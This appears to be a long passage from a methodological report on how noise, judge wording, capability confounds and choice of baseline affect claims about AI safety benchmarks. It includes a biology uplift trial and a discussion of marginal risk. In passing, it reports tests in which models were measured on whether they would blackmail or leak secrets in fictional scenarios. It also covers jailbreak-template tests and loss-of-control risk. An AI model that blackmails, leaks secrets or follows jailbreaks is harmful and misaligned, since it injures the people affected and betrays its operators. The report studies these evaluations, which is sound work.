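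Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's choice of words less random. Miller advises against this unless the model will also be deployed at that temperature. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time will tend to answer correctly every time, and one that would answer correctly 40% of the time will always fail. In his example, this removes the variation between attempts but triples the variation between questions, so the total is the same as it was with one attempt per question at the original temperature.

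### The same models, tested twice

Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's responses, doesn't make a test repeatable. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B and three retrained versions at temperature zero on 200 harmful prompts, with one response per prompt. They then repeated the test with the same model files and recorded settings. The version retrained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, had an unsafe rate 3.0 points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second.

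At most one response in 100 was identical in the two runs. Responses typically matched for the first 400 to 500 characters and then diverged. Computers can round numbers slightly differently depending on which requests they process together, which can change one word and then everything after it. The judge contributed little to the reversal. When Latif and colleagues had it label the second run's saved responses five times, it gave the same label all five times in 98.7% of cases, and the GRPO version still led by 4.5 points using the majority labels.

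By the usual formula for independent results, a 5.5-point difference on 200 prompts is about two standard errors from zero in this case. A developer who ran the test only once and happened to get the second result could have announced a significant improvement in safety.

For their main comparison, Latif and colleagues collected eight responses per prompt at a moderate temperature. The original model gave 247 unsafe responses out of 1,600 and the GRPO version gave 244, a difference of −0.2 points with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.6. Their own method, ESPG, changed the unsafe rate by −5.5 points, with an interval from −7.6 to −3.5. That reduction is well supported, but the same 5.5-point figure for GRPO was mostly noise.

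Other software settings can have a consistent effect that averaging won't remove. In a separate audit at zero temperature, VibeThinker-3B often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and completed only 63.8% of its answers to AILuminate's practice prompts. Its violation rate was 18.3% of completed answers, or 11.7% of all prompts if unfinished answers counted as safe. At a temperature that allowed some randomness, it completed 97% of its answers on the 200-prompt test.

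Larger tests have the same problem. A version of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, had unsafe rates of 3.0% and 4.8% on two benchmarks in one run and 3.9% and 5.4% in another. Both differences are larger than the half-point gain in our example, although the model had not changed.

### How many runs are enough?

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *When No Benchmark Exists*, using tests in which one AI model, the auditor, converses with the model under test and a judge rates the outcome. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. They ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times in each configuration, drew random subsets of the ten runs, and measured how far each subset's average was from the average of all ten. For models with their safety training intact, the typical gap was 8.3 points for a single run and 0.9 for nine. They conclude that ten runs bring the score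 to within about one point.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the subsets come from the same ten runs as the reference. Nine runs drawn from ten will have nearly the same average as the ten. For subsets of k different runs, the typical gap is proportional to √(1/k − 1/10). It therefore falls by a factor of nine between one run and nine, however noisy the test is, and the published figures fall by the same factor.

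It is more useful to know how far an average of ten runs would typically be from the average of a very large number of new runs. If the runs are independent, a typical single-run gap of 8.3 points implies a typical error of about 2.8 points for the ten-run average. Two equally safe models would then typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Gautam and colleagues rely on differences of 5 to 20 points when they use the method to compare two models for public services in Norway. Chance could explain a difference of 5 points, but not the larger differences in that range.

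Gautam and colleagues found that the model under test explained the largest share of the variation in scores, but that the auditor and the judge each explained a substantial share. Like Ghosh and colleagues, they argue that much of the judge's effect cancels out in a comparison, but a different auditor can change the result of the comparison. Repeating a test with the same auditor would not reveal this effect.

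### Changing the judge

A judge can be consistent and still be unusually strict or lenient. When Latif and colleagues gave three judge models the same set of responses, one marked about 23% unsafe, another 16% and the third 11%. Each judge's verdicts changed little when it was run again. Rerunning the same judge therefore measures only a small part of the uncertainty in its labels.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied the judge's instructions instead. Six models each gave one answer to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled all the answers under 12 different sets of instructions, which all used the same definition of harm. Zhang told the judge either to check each claim separately or to give an overall verdict, and either described it as an expert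 or didn't. Zhang worded each of these four combinations in three ways.

The measured rate of harmful answers for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. The average swing for the six models was 13.4 points, and most of it came from wording. For example, DeepSeek V3's rate was 15.3% when the instructions called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% when they called it a "seasoned content safety specialist", with other small changes. GPT-4.1's rate changed the least, but its swing of 2.1 points was still four times the gain in our example.

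The size of the swings depends heavily on copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The average rate for these requests moved by 39.6 points, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. A benchmark without copyright requests would probably be much more stable, but the wording would still matter when the gain is half a point.

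Using the same instructions for both models removes only some of the effect of wording. Across the 12 sets of instructions, the rates for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each varied by more than 17 points. The difference between them varied by 9 points, from GLM-5 being 1.8 points safer to Sonnet being 7.2 points safer. Changing the wording could therefore reverse a small difference between models, but large differences did not reverse. DeepSeek V3, for example, had the highest rate under all 12 sets.

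In a supplementary test, Zhang divided the 12 sets of instructions among three judge models. Average agreement between pairs of configurations (Cohen's kappa) was 0.47, compared with 0.62 when Sonnet did all the judging. Each judge model used different instructions, so the test can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of the instructions. Zhang also didn't collect human labels, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate. An evaluator who wants to defend a small gain can still judge both models under several reasonable wordings and report the difference under each.

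### Training the model again

A developer who trains one model with a new method and one without it has only one sample of each method, no matter how many prompts the test contains. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models trained identically except for the seed of their initial training fail on noticeably different prompts.

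To claim that a method makes models safer, a developer should therefore train several models with each method and treat each model as one observation. This is expensive, and Latif and colleagues trained only one model per method. Their interval for ESPG supports the claim that the one model they trained with it became safer than the original, but not that ESPG would produce a safer model with another seed.

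### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all with a true violation rate of 2.0%, and tests each on its own random set of 400 prompts. The versions will average about eight violations each, but the best one will have only about four on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, it will seem to have about half the violations of the others, although all ten are equally safe. Counting only the best of the random guessers in the second section raised the score in the same way. If all ten versions get the same prompts, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the effect is usually smaller.

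False alarms also become more likely when a developer compares two models in many categories and reports the ones that improved. With a significance threshold of 0.05, a comparison between equally safe models has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across 12 independent categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A reader who sees only "significantly safer on privacy" needs to know how many other categories the developer checked.

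One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Latif and colleagues compared three retrained models with the original, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the p-value for the ESPG result is still well below it. But the correction makes small gains even harder to confirm. With 12 comparisons, our example would need about 18,900 prompts instead of 10,800. The correction also works only if developers count everything they tried, including abandoned versions and alternative judges. They can avoid this counting by testing the chosen model once on prompts that nobody used during development. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they had checked earlier exploratory models on their test prompts.

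### Gains that fall short of significance

An improvement can be real and worth having even if the test is too small to confirm it. A test with 8% power will miss a true half-point gain 92% of the time, so a non-significant result from it is no evidence that the models are equally safe.

Treating a p-value of 0.05 as a sharp boundary can also throw away useful information. Latif and colleagues compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 6.2, 9.2 and 3.2 points in the three smaller sizes, all statistically significant. In the largest, it raised the rate by 1.7 points, with a p-value of 0.0535. Concluding that reasoning has no effect on the largest model would be odd, because the estimate is also an increase and barely misses the threshold.

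For someone who has to choose a model today, the better score is still the best available guide. If nothing else favoured either version beforehand, 8 violations for the old version and 6 for the new one would give the new version roughly a 70% chance of being safer. That is a good enough reason to pick it when the two cost the same and do equally well at everything else.

This gain is a much weaker reason to accept a drawback, such as more refusals of harmless requests, or to remove a filter because the model now seems safer. There is a 30% chance that the update made violations more common, and the interval includes a doubling of the violation rate. The operator should want better evidence before giving anything up.

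Publishing only the significant results wouldn't solve the problem either. If the old version had eight violations and the two versions were tested on independent sets of prompts, the improvement would be significant only if the new version had at most one violation, an apparent gain of at least 1.75 points. If the true gain is half a point, a significant gain in a test of this size would therefore greatly exaggerate it, and readers who saw only the significant results would expect far too much from such updates.

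Small results are more useful when developers publish all of them, including the losses, with their counts, so that others can combine them. If the prompts and the judge are comparable, about 27 independent tests of 400 prompts would provide the 10,800 prompts per version needed to detect this gain.

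## Is the gain more than a gain in general capability?

A gain that is clearly larger than the noise may still have nothing to do with work on safety. New models usually read, reason and recall facts better than old ones, and on some safety benchmarks those skills alone raise the score. An evaluator therefore needs another baseline, the safety score one would expect from a model's general capability.

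Suppose (with invented numbers) that, across many models, the safety score tends to rise by 4 points for every 10 points on a capability test.

| | Capability | Expected safety score | Actual safety score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| New model A | 60 | 84 | 83 | −1 |
| New model B | 50 | 80 | 83 | +3 |

Both new models score 4 points higher than the old one. Model A's gain is exactly what we would expect from its higher capability. Model B is no more capable than the old model, so none of its gain can be explained that way. The residual, which is the actual score minus the score expected from capability, therefore rises only for Model B.

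### Measuring the link with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced a general way to measure how closely a safety benchmark follows capability. The title is their term for passing off capability improvements as safety progress. They put 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks onto a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that varies most across the models. This sum, the first principal component, is each model's capability score, and it captured 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.

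They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the two rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low. The safety benchmarks fell into three classes:

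| Link with capability | Example | What a high score means | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | ETHICS | The model recognises what is morally acceptable in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| Low | Discrim-Eval | The model's decisions about people vary little with age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| Negative | WMDP (biology) | The model gets questions about hazardous biology wrong | −0.88 |

Scores on about half the benchmarks closely followed general capability. A more capable model should do better on ETHICS even if no one has worked on its ethics. It should do worse on WMDP, so a more capable model that only matches its predecessor's score there has beaten this baseline. It can do this by refusing to answer, for example.

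The boundaries between the classes are approximate. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7. To estimate how many points to expect from a given rise in capability, a reader needs the slope of the line rather than the correlation. The slope was 0.4 in the invented example.

Two metrics computed from the same answers can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Ren and colleagues show this for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, the Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score includes an extra term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so it can improve even when calibration doesn't.

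Newer models show a similar pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks on the same subject, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was negative.

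A model can score higher on BBQ, a test of social bias, just by reading more carefully. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reads carelessly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

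Some of these links may come from the tests' format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. A multiple-choice safety test might therefore agree with MMLU partly because both are multiple choice.

### Correlating the residuals

Residuals can also show whether two safety tests have anything in common besides capability. On a chart of safety score against capability, with one dot per model, a model's residual is its height above or below the best-fit line. Correlating the models' residuals on one test with their residuals on the other gives a partial correlation. It is positive if models that are safer than expected for their capability on one test tend to be so on the other.

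For ordinary correlations and straight lines, there is a shortcut. If the two tests have a correlation r₁₂ with each other, and correlations r₁ and r₂ with capability, the partial correlation is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If two tests correlate with capability at 0.7 and 0.8 and share nothing else, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is then zero, because its numerator is 0.56 − 0.56.

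### What the agent-safety audit found

Wang and colleagues found in their audit that always answering "unsafe" gets a higher F1 score on R-Judge than five models did. They also compared agent-safety scores with capability, which they measured by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA.

On R-Judge, the link with capability depends on the metric. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU at +0.71, and specificity at only +0.16. Wang and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy includes recall, but recall alone correlated at only +0.40. A likely explanation is that models differ in how readily they flag records as unsafe. Flagging more records raises recall but lowers specificity, and averaging the two cancels much of this effect. What remains is mostly the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones, which depends more on capability.

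A low correlation with capability doesn't make specificity the better safety metric, because scores assigned by coin flip would also have a correlation of about zero.

The audit also shows how easily a small panel of models can mislead. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless records were worse at avoiding harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as two unrelated rankings of seven models would. Similarly, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models tested.

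The sample-size reasoning for prompts applies to models too. If n models are independent, the smallest correlation that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3)),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the power calculation in the previous section. This gives 0.89 for seven models and 0.62 for 18. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models. Models from the same developer tend to resemble one another, so the real requirement is probably higher. Even at 18 models, leaving out one developer could move the correlation of +0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

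Wang and colleagues asked whether the safety scores predict anything that MMLU and GPQA don't. One outcome they tested was success on retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The capability measure correlated with success at +0.60. Controlling for capability, the partial correlations for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranged from −0.23 to +0.19, and none was statistically significant. A study of this size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or larger, so moderate links remain possible. AgentHarm's interval, for instance, runs from −0.79 to +0.23.

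The clearest link was between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test that gave each model 50 forbidden requests using three published jailbreak templates. The partial correlation across 19 models was +0.72, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Adjusting for capability changed the correlation little, because capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance in this group (+0.08). Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected, and it is weak evidence about other kinds of safety.

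AgentHarm's score counts failed attempts as safe, but these alone don't explain the link. When Wang and colleagues used the share of tasks each model refused instead of the AgentHarm score, the partial correlation was still +0.67. However, two models had no usable AgentHarm score, which weakens the result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

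Safety benchmarks with little connection to capability don't necessarily measure the same kind of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data to compare such benchmarks. Three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the benchmarks were only weakly related to one another. A gain beyond the capability baseline on one such benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a gain on the others.

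### What MMLU and GPQA leave out

MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, but not whether a model can plan a long task or use tools, both of which AgentHarm requires. If two models have equal MMLU and GPQA scores but one is poor at calling tools, the adjustment would count that model's failures on AgentHarm as safety beyond what capability predicts. Wang and colleagues tried a tool-calling benchmark in a pilot, but its scores depended heavily on exact syntax.

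A model can also look less safe because it is less capable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on narrow tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one version of a Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A later version that wrote proper sentences could appear safer merely because its replies were coherent enough to classify.

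LMArena ratings, which come from users voting for the better of two answers, are also an imperfect measure of capability because votes partly reflect style and helpfulness. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose harmful actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena rating. Ren and colleagues treated the same rating as an alignment benchmark and found a correlation of 0.62 with their capability score.

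Even a good capability measure may predict safety poorly. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Three models with nearly equal capability scores had very different safety scores: 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. Across the first 21 models, more capable ones tended to score lower on safety (ρ = −0.44), but adding 19 others weakened the correlation to −0.16. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

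Comparing models from one developer removes some of this variation. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 on capability and 0.11 on avoiding harm. If that pattern holds, greater capability should do little to raise a new model's score for avoiding harm on this benchmark, though two pairs of models are weak evidence for a baseline.

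### Does safety that comes from capability count?

Ren and colleagues argue that developers should claim safety progress only when safety improves by more than the gain in capability would predict. Otherwise a company could train a larger model, report its higher ETHICS score and call the result safety research. Funding might also go to problems that would go away anyway as models get larger, rather than to problems that persist or get worse. They therefore want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation to capability.

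On the other hand, a safety improvement still matters if it comes from greater capability. If a stronger model detects that a request for help with "account recovery" is an attempted fraud, the intended victim is better off whatever caused the improvement. Someone choosing between two finished models should care about their actual scores on the relevant tests, and adjusting those scores for capability could lead to the wrong choice. Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some safety properties, but reply that it also increases the harm a model could do if misused, so overall risk need not fall.

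Adjustment can also remove a real effect of safety work. Suppose model A's developer trained it to read requests more carefully, and this raised both its capability score and its safety score. Its residual would still be −1, even though the training caused the entire 4-point gain. The line may also overstate the effect of capability. If the developers with the most capable models also spend the most on safety, the line's slope includes part of the effect of that spending.

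*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how much an adjustment can weaken a correlation. Ten models answered translated MMLU questions in ten languages, and their accuracy correlated at +0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity and −0.47 with the success rate of attacks. Subtracting each model's and each language's average reduced the correlations to +0.23 and −0.03, so most of the original correlations came from differences between whole models and between whole languages. But those averages include capability. If models are easier to attack in languages they understand poorly, subtracting the language averages removes that effect as well.

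A line fitted across many developers' models is too imprecise a baseline for judging a small gain. Equally capable models can differ by tens of points on a safety benchmark, so the line can't show whether a half-point gain is more than capability predicts. A developer who wants to attribute a gain to a safety method can instead train the same starting model with and without the method, and publish both versions' capability and safety scores. If capability stays level, it probably doesn't explain the gain. If capability also rises, the comparison still shows the method's effect on safety, but not whether ordinary capability training would have had the same effect.

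## When should the reference be people, or the world without the model?

A developer can show that a new training method makes a model safer without showing how dangerous the model still is. For risks such as help with biological weapons, evaluators often look for a reference that doesn't involve AI. They can use a human baseline, in which people take the model's test, or a no-AI control, in which people do a task without the model.

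### What a human baseline must specify

Readers can't fully interpret a claim that a model is "better than experts" unless they know who the experts were and which questions they answered. On a virology test, the experts might be doctoral students or people who have run laboratories for twenty years. They might also have skipped questions outside their own speciality, in which case their average covers an easier set of questions than the model's.

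The number of people matters as much as the number of questions. Suppose 12 specialists average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between individuals. The standard error of the average is then 15/√12, or 4.3 points, and with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A model that scores 66% is above their average but well inside that interval. It also matters whether the reference is the average or the best score, since the best of 12 such specialists would typically score around 84%.

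Working conditions also change the human baseline. People paid a flat fee have more reason to rush than people paid a bonus for correct answers. An hour per question will usually produce better answers than five minutes, and access to a search engine may help even more. Developers often work hard to get the best performance out of a model, for example by rewriting its prompts. If the people had one unpractised attempt, part of the model's lead comes from that difference in effort.

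People and the model also need to answer the same questions and be scored the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. In the format that the test's makers recommend, which requires finding every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The question sets differed slightly, but the format probably explains most of the drop. Comparing a model's score in the easier format with people's scores in the harder one could therefore overstate the model's performance relative to people by 15 points or more.

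Published baselines often fall short of these requirements. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used research on measurement and AI evaluation to draw up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 published baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They therefore doubt many claims of "super-human" performance.

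A human baseline needs more rigour when the gap between the model's score and people's scores is small. If specialists average 30% and the model scores 90%, a dozen people are enough to show which did better. If the model leads by only three points, a different group of volunteers could reverse the result.

### Reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer who used a human baseline should report:

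- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how the developer got them to perform at their best

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, then give and explain another comparison point. This could be an earlier model's score, though readers would also need to know what that model could do.

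McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Doing this before testing makes a human baseline much more useful, because a developer who waits until afterwards can pick whichever group of people suits the result. If a developer says in advance that a score below the expert average would rule out concern, readers can hold it to that.

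When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer omit them from the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could describe a poor baseline in full and still meet it.

Reed and colleagues compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, with the STREAM standard. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for tests with and without a human baseline, so the comparison counts 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of the 16, a report met it fully. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what evidence would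 overturn the conclusions.

The reports did worse on individual tests than in this combined record. For any single test, the Claude report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it had become. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. The model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is far more worrying than a modest gain over the previous version.

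As Reed and colleagues disclose, the experts took the harder format of the Virology Capabilities Test and Gemini took the easier one, so the chart overstates the model's position on that test.

The three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether developers now follow the standard. Reed and colleagues also chose some of the most detailed reports available, and other developers had published less or nothing. Reed and both colleagues had helped write STREAM, so to limit bias, two of them judged most tests independently and the group invited the companies to dispute the results.

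### A trial with and without the models

An expert baseline shows how much a model knows, but testing whether a beginner with the model could do the laboratory work requires a control group without AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a comparison with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

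To keep AI away from the control group, Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 still reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

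The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus.

| | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Statistical model's estimate, all three core tasks | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
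| Statistical model's estimate, a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes would have put that group ahead. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by the interval for the ratio gives a range of about 1.6% to 17% for the completion rate with models. The results are therefore consistent with models hindering beginners, making no difference, or more than doubling their completion rate.

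Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that far more people would complete the core tasks, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would require about 400 people per group, by the sample-size formula from the section on noise.

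In cell culture, however, far more of the internet group succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. Had they used an expert's guess instead of a control group, the baseline would have been too high for the whole sequence and too low for cell culture.

The researchers also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It gives the estimate of 1.42 for a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 is a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The main outcome's interval happens to have the same upper limit, but it describes a different quantity.

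Hong and colleagues interpret the upper limit as probably ruling out more than a 2.6-fold effect on a typical task. The limit is less informative about a whole project, because effects can compound across tasks. If success at each task were independent, a ratio of 1.42 on each of three tasks would become 2.9 for completing all three. The trial's estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence shows no sign of such compounding, although its interval is wide.

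Other results point to modest help. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the p-value for success at cell culture was 0.059 even on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence that models help, and it would be higher on a two-sided test.

The leading models already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners may not know what to ask a model and may not notice its mistakes, and some techniques are easier to learn by watching. A high score against an expert baseline is therefore poor evidence of how much a model helps a beginner.

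The trial is also a poor guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Its models date from mid-2025, and newer models, more practised users or automated tools could produce larger effects. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

### Marginal risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that risk managers in most industries estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, before and after precautions. Many AI developers instead estimate marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline state of the world. This is generally easier, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on their absolute probability.

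*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to use a world without the model as the reference. Analysts break a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into parts and estimate each part as it would be without language models, using past incidents, historical frequencies and expert review. They then estimate each part as it would be if language models were available, and take the difference. The approach works less well for loss of human control over an AI system, since that risk does not exist without AI.

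*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise does far more harm when the risk is common. Its example compares heart attacks and shark attacks, each becoming 5% deadlier. If heart attacks killed a million people a year and sharks killed ten (round, invented numbers), the increases would be 50,000 deaths and half a death, respectively.

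The developer also has to choose the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The internet group in the biology trial is close to a pre-AI baseline. Some developers use the technology of 2023 as their pre-AI baseline, although capable chatbots were already on sale that year.

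### How small steps add up

Suppose 10% of would-be attackers can complete a dangerous task with ordinary tools, and five models then come out, each slightly more helpful than the last.

| | Attackers who succeed | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | | |
| Release 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Release 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
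| Release 3 | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Release 4 | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Release 5 | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

If developers accept any increase below 5 points, all five releases pass when each is compared with the previous one, but the third fails when compared with the pre-AI baseline. By the fifth release, attackers succeed twice as often as they did before AI, although no release raised their success rate by more than 2 points.

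A limit set as a percentage of the previous level would be worse. The first release raises the success rate by a fifth, from 10% to 12%. If every later release could also raise it by a fifth, the rate after five releases would be 10% × 1.2⁵, or about 25%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth if developers use existing models as the baseline. It calls the practice a "slippery slope", especially for models whose weights anyone can download, and recommends comparing models with people who have no AI assistance.

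Small steps are also much harder to measure. To have 80% power, a trial would need about 3,800 people per group to detect the rise from 10% to 12% and about 6,000 to detect the rise from 18% to 20%, but only about 200 to detect the full rise from 10% to 20%. A developer who tests each release against the last could therefore truthfully report no significant increase five times in a row.

### The case for a post-AI baseline

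A pre-AI baseline has a serious drawback, because it attributes risk from existing models to a new one. Suppose another developer releases a sixth model that is no more helpful to attackers than the fifth. A pre-AI comparison would still show an increase of 10 points. If the fifth model is free to download, strict safeguards on the sixth would inconvenience legitimate researchers and stop few attackers.

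Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned similarly in the safety policies reviewed in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic argued that if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would be "small". OpenAI argued that such a release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. Williams and colleagues find this reasonable on its face, but add that companies also have a commercial motive, which none of them states, because safeguards take time and money.

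Williams and colleagues reply that the total risk stays the same only under conditions that often don't hold. Attackers have to know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily, but an attacker may know only a famous chatbot and not the obscure downloadable model that would help them more. Having both models must also be no more useful than having one, which they consider unlikely because models have different strengths.

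The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000, a million new users means about 100 more people at risk, whatever other chatbots do. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second, independent model with the same chance raises the total risk to nearly 2%.

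A developer also needs to know what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and competitors don't publish all of this. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. If a developer overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates that model's safeguards, it may weaken its own safeguards for no good reason.

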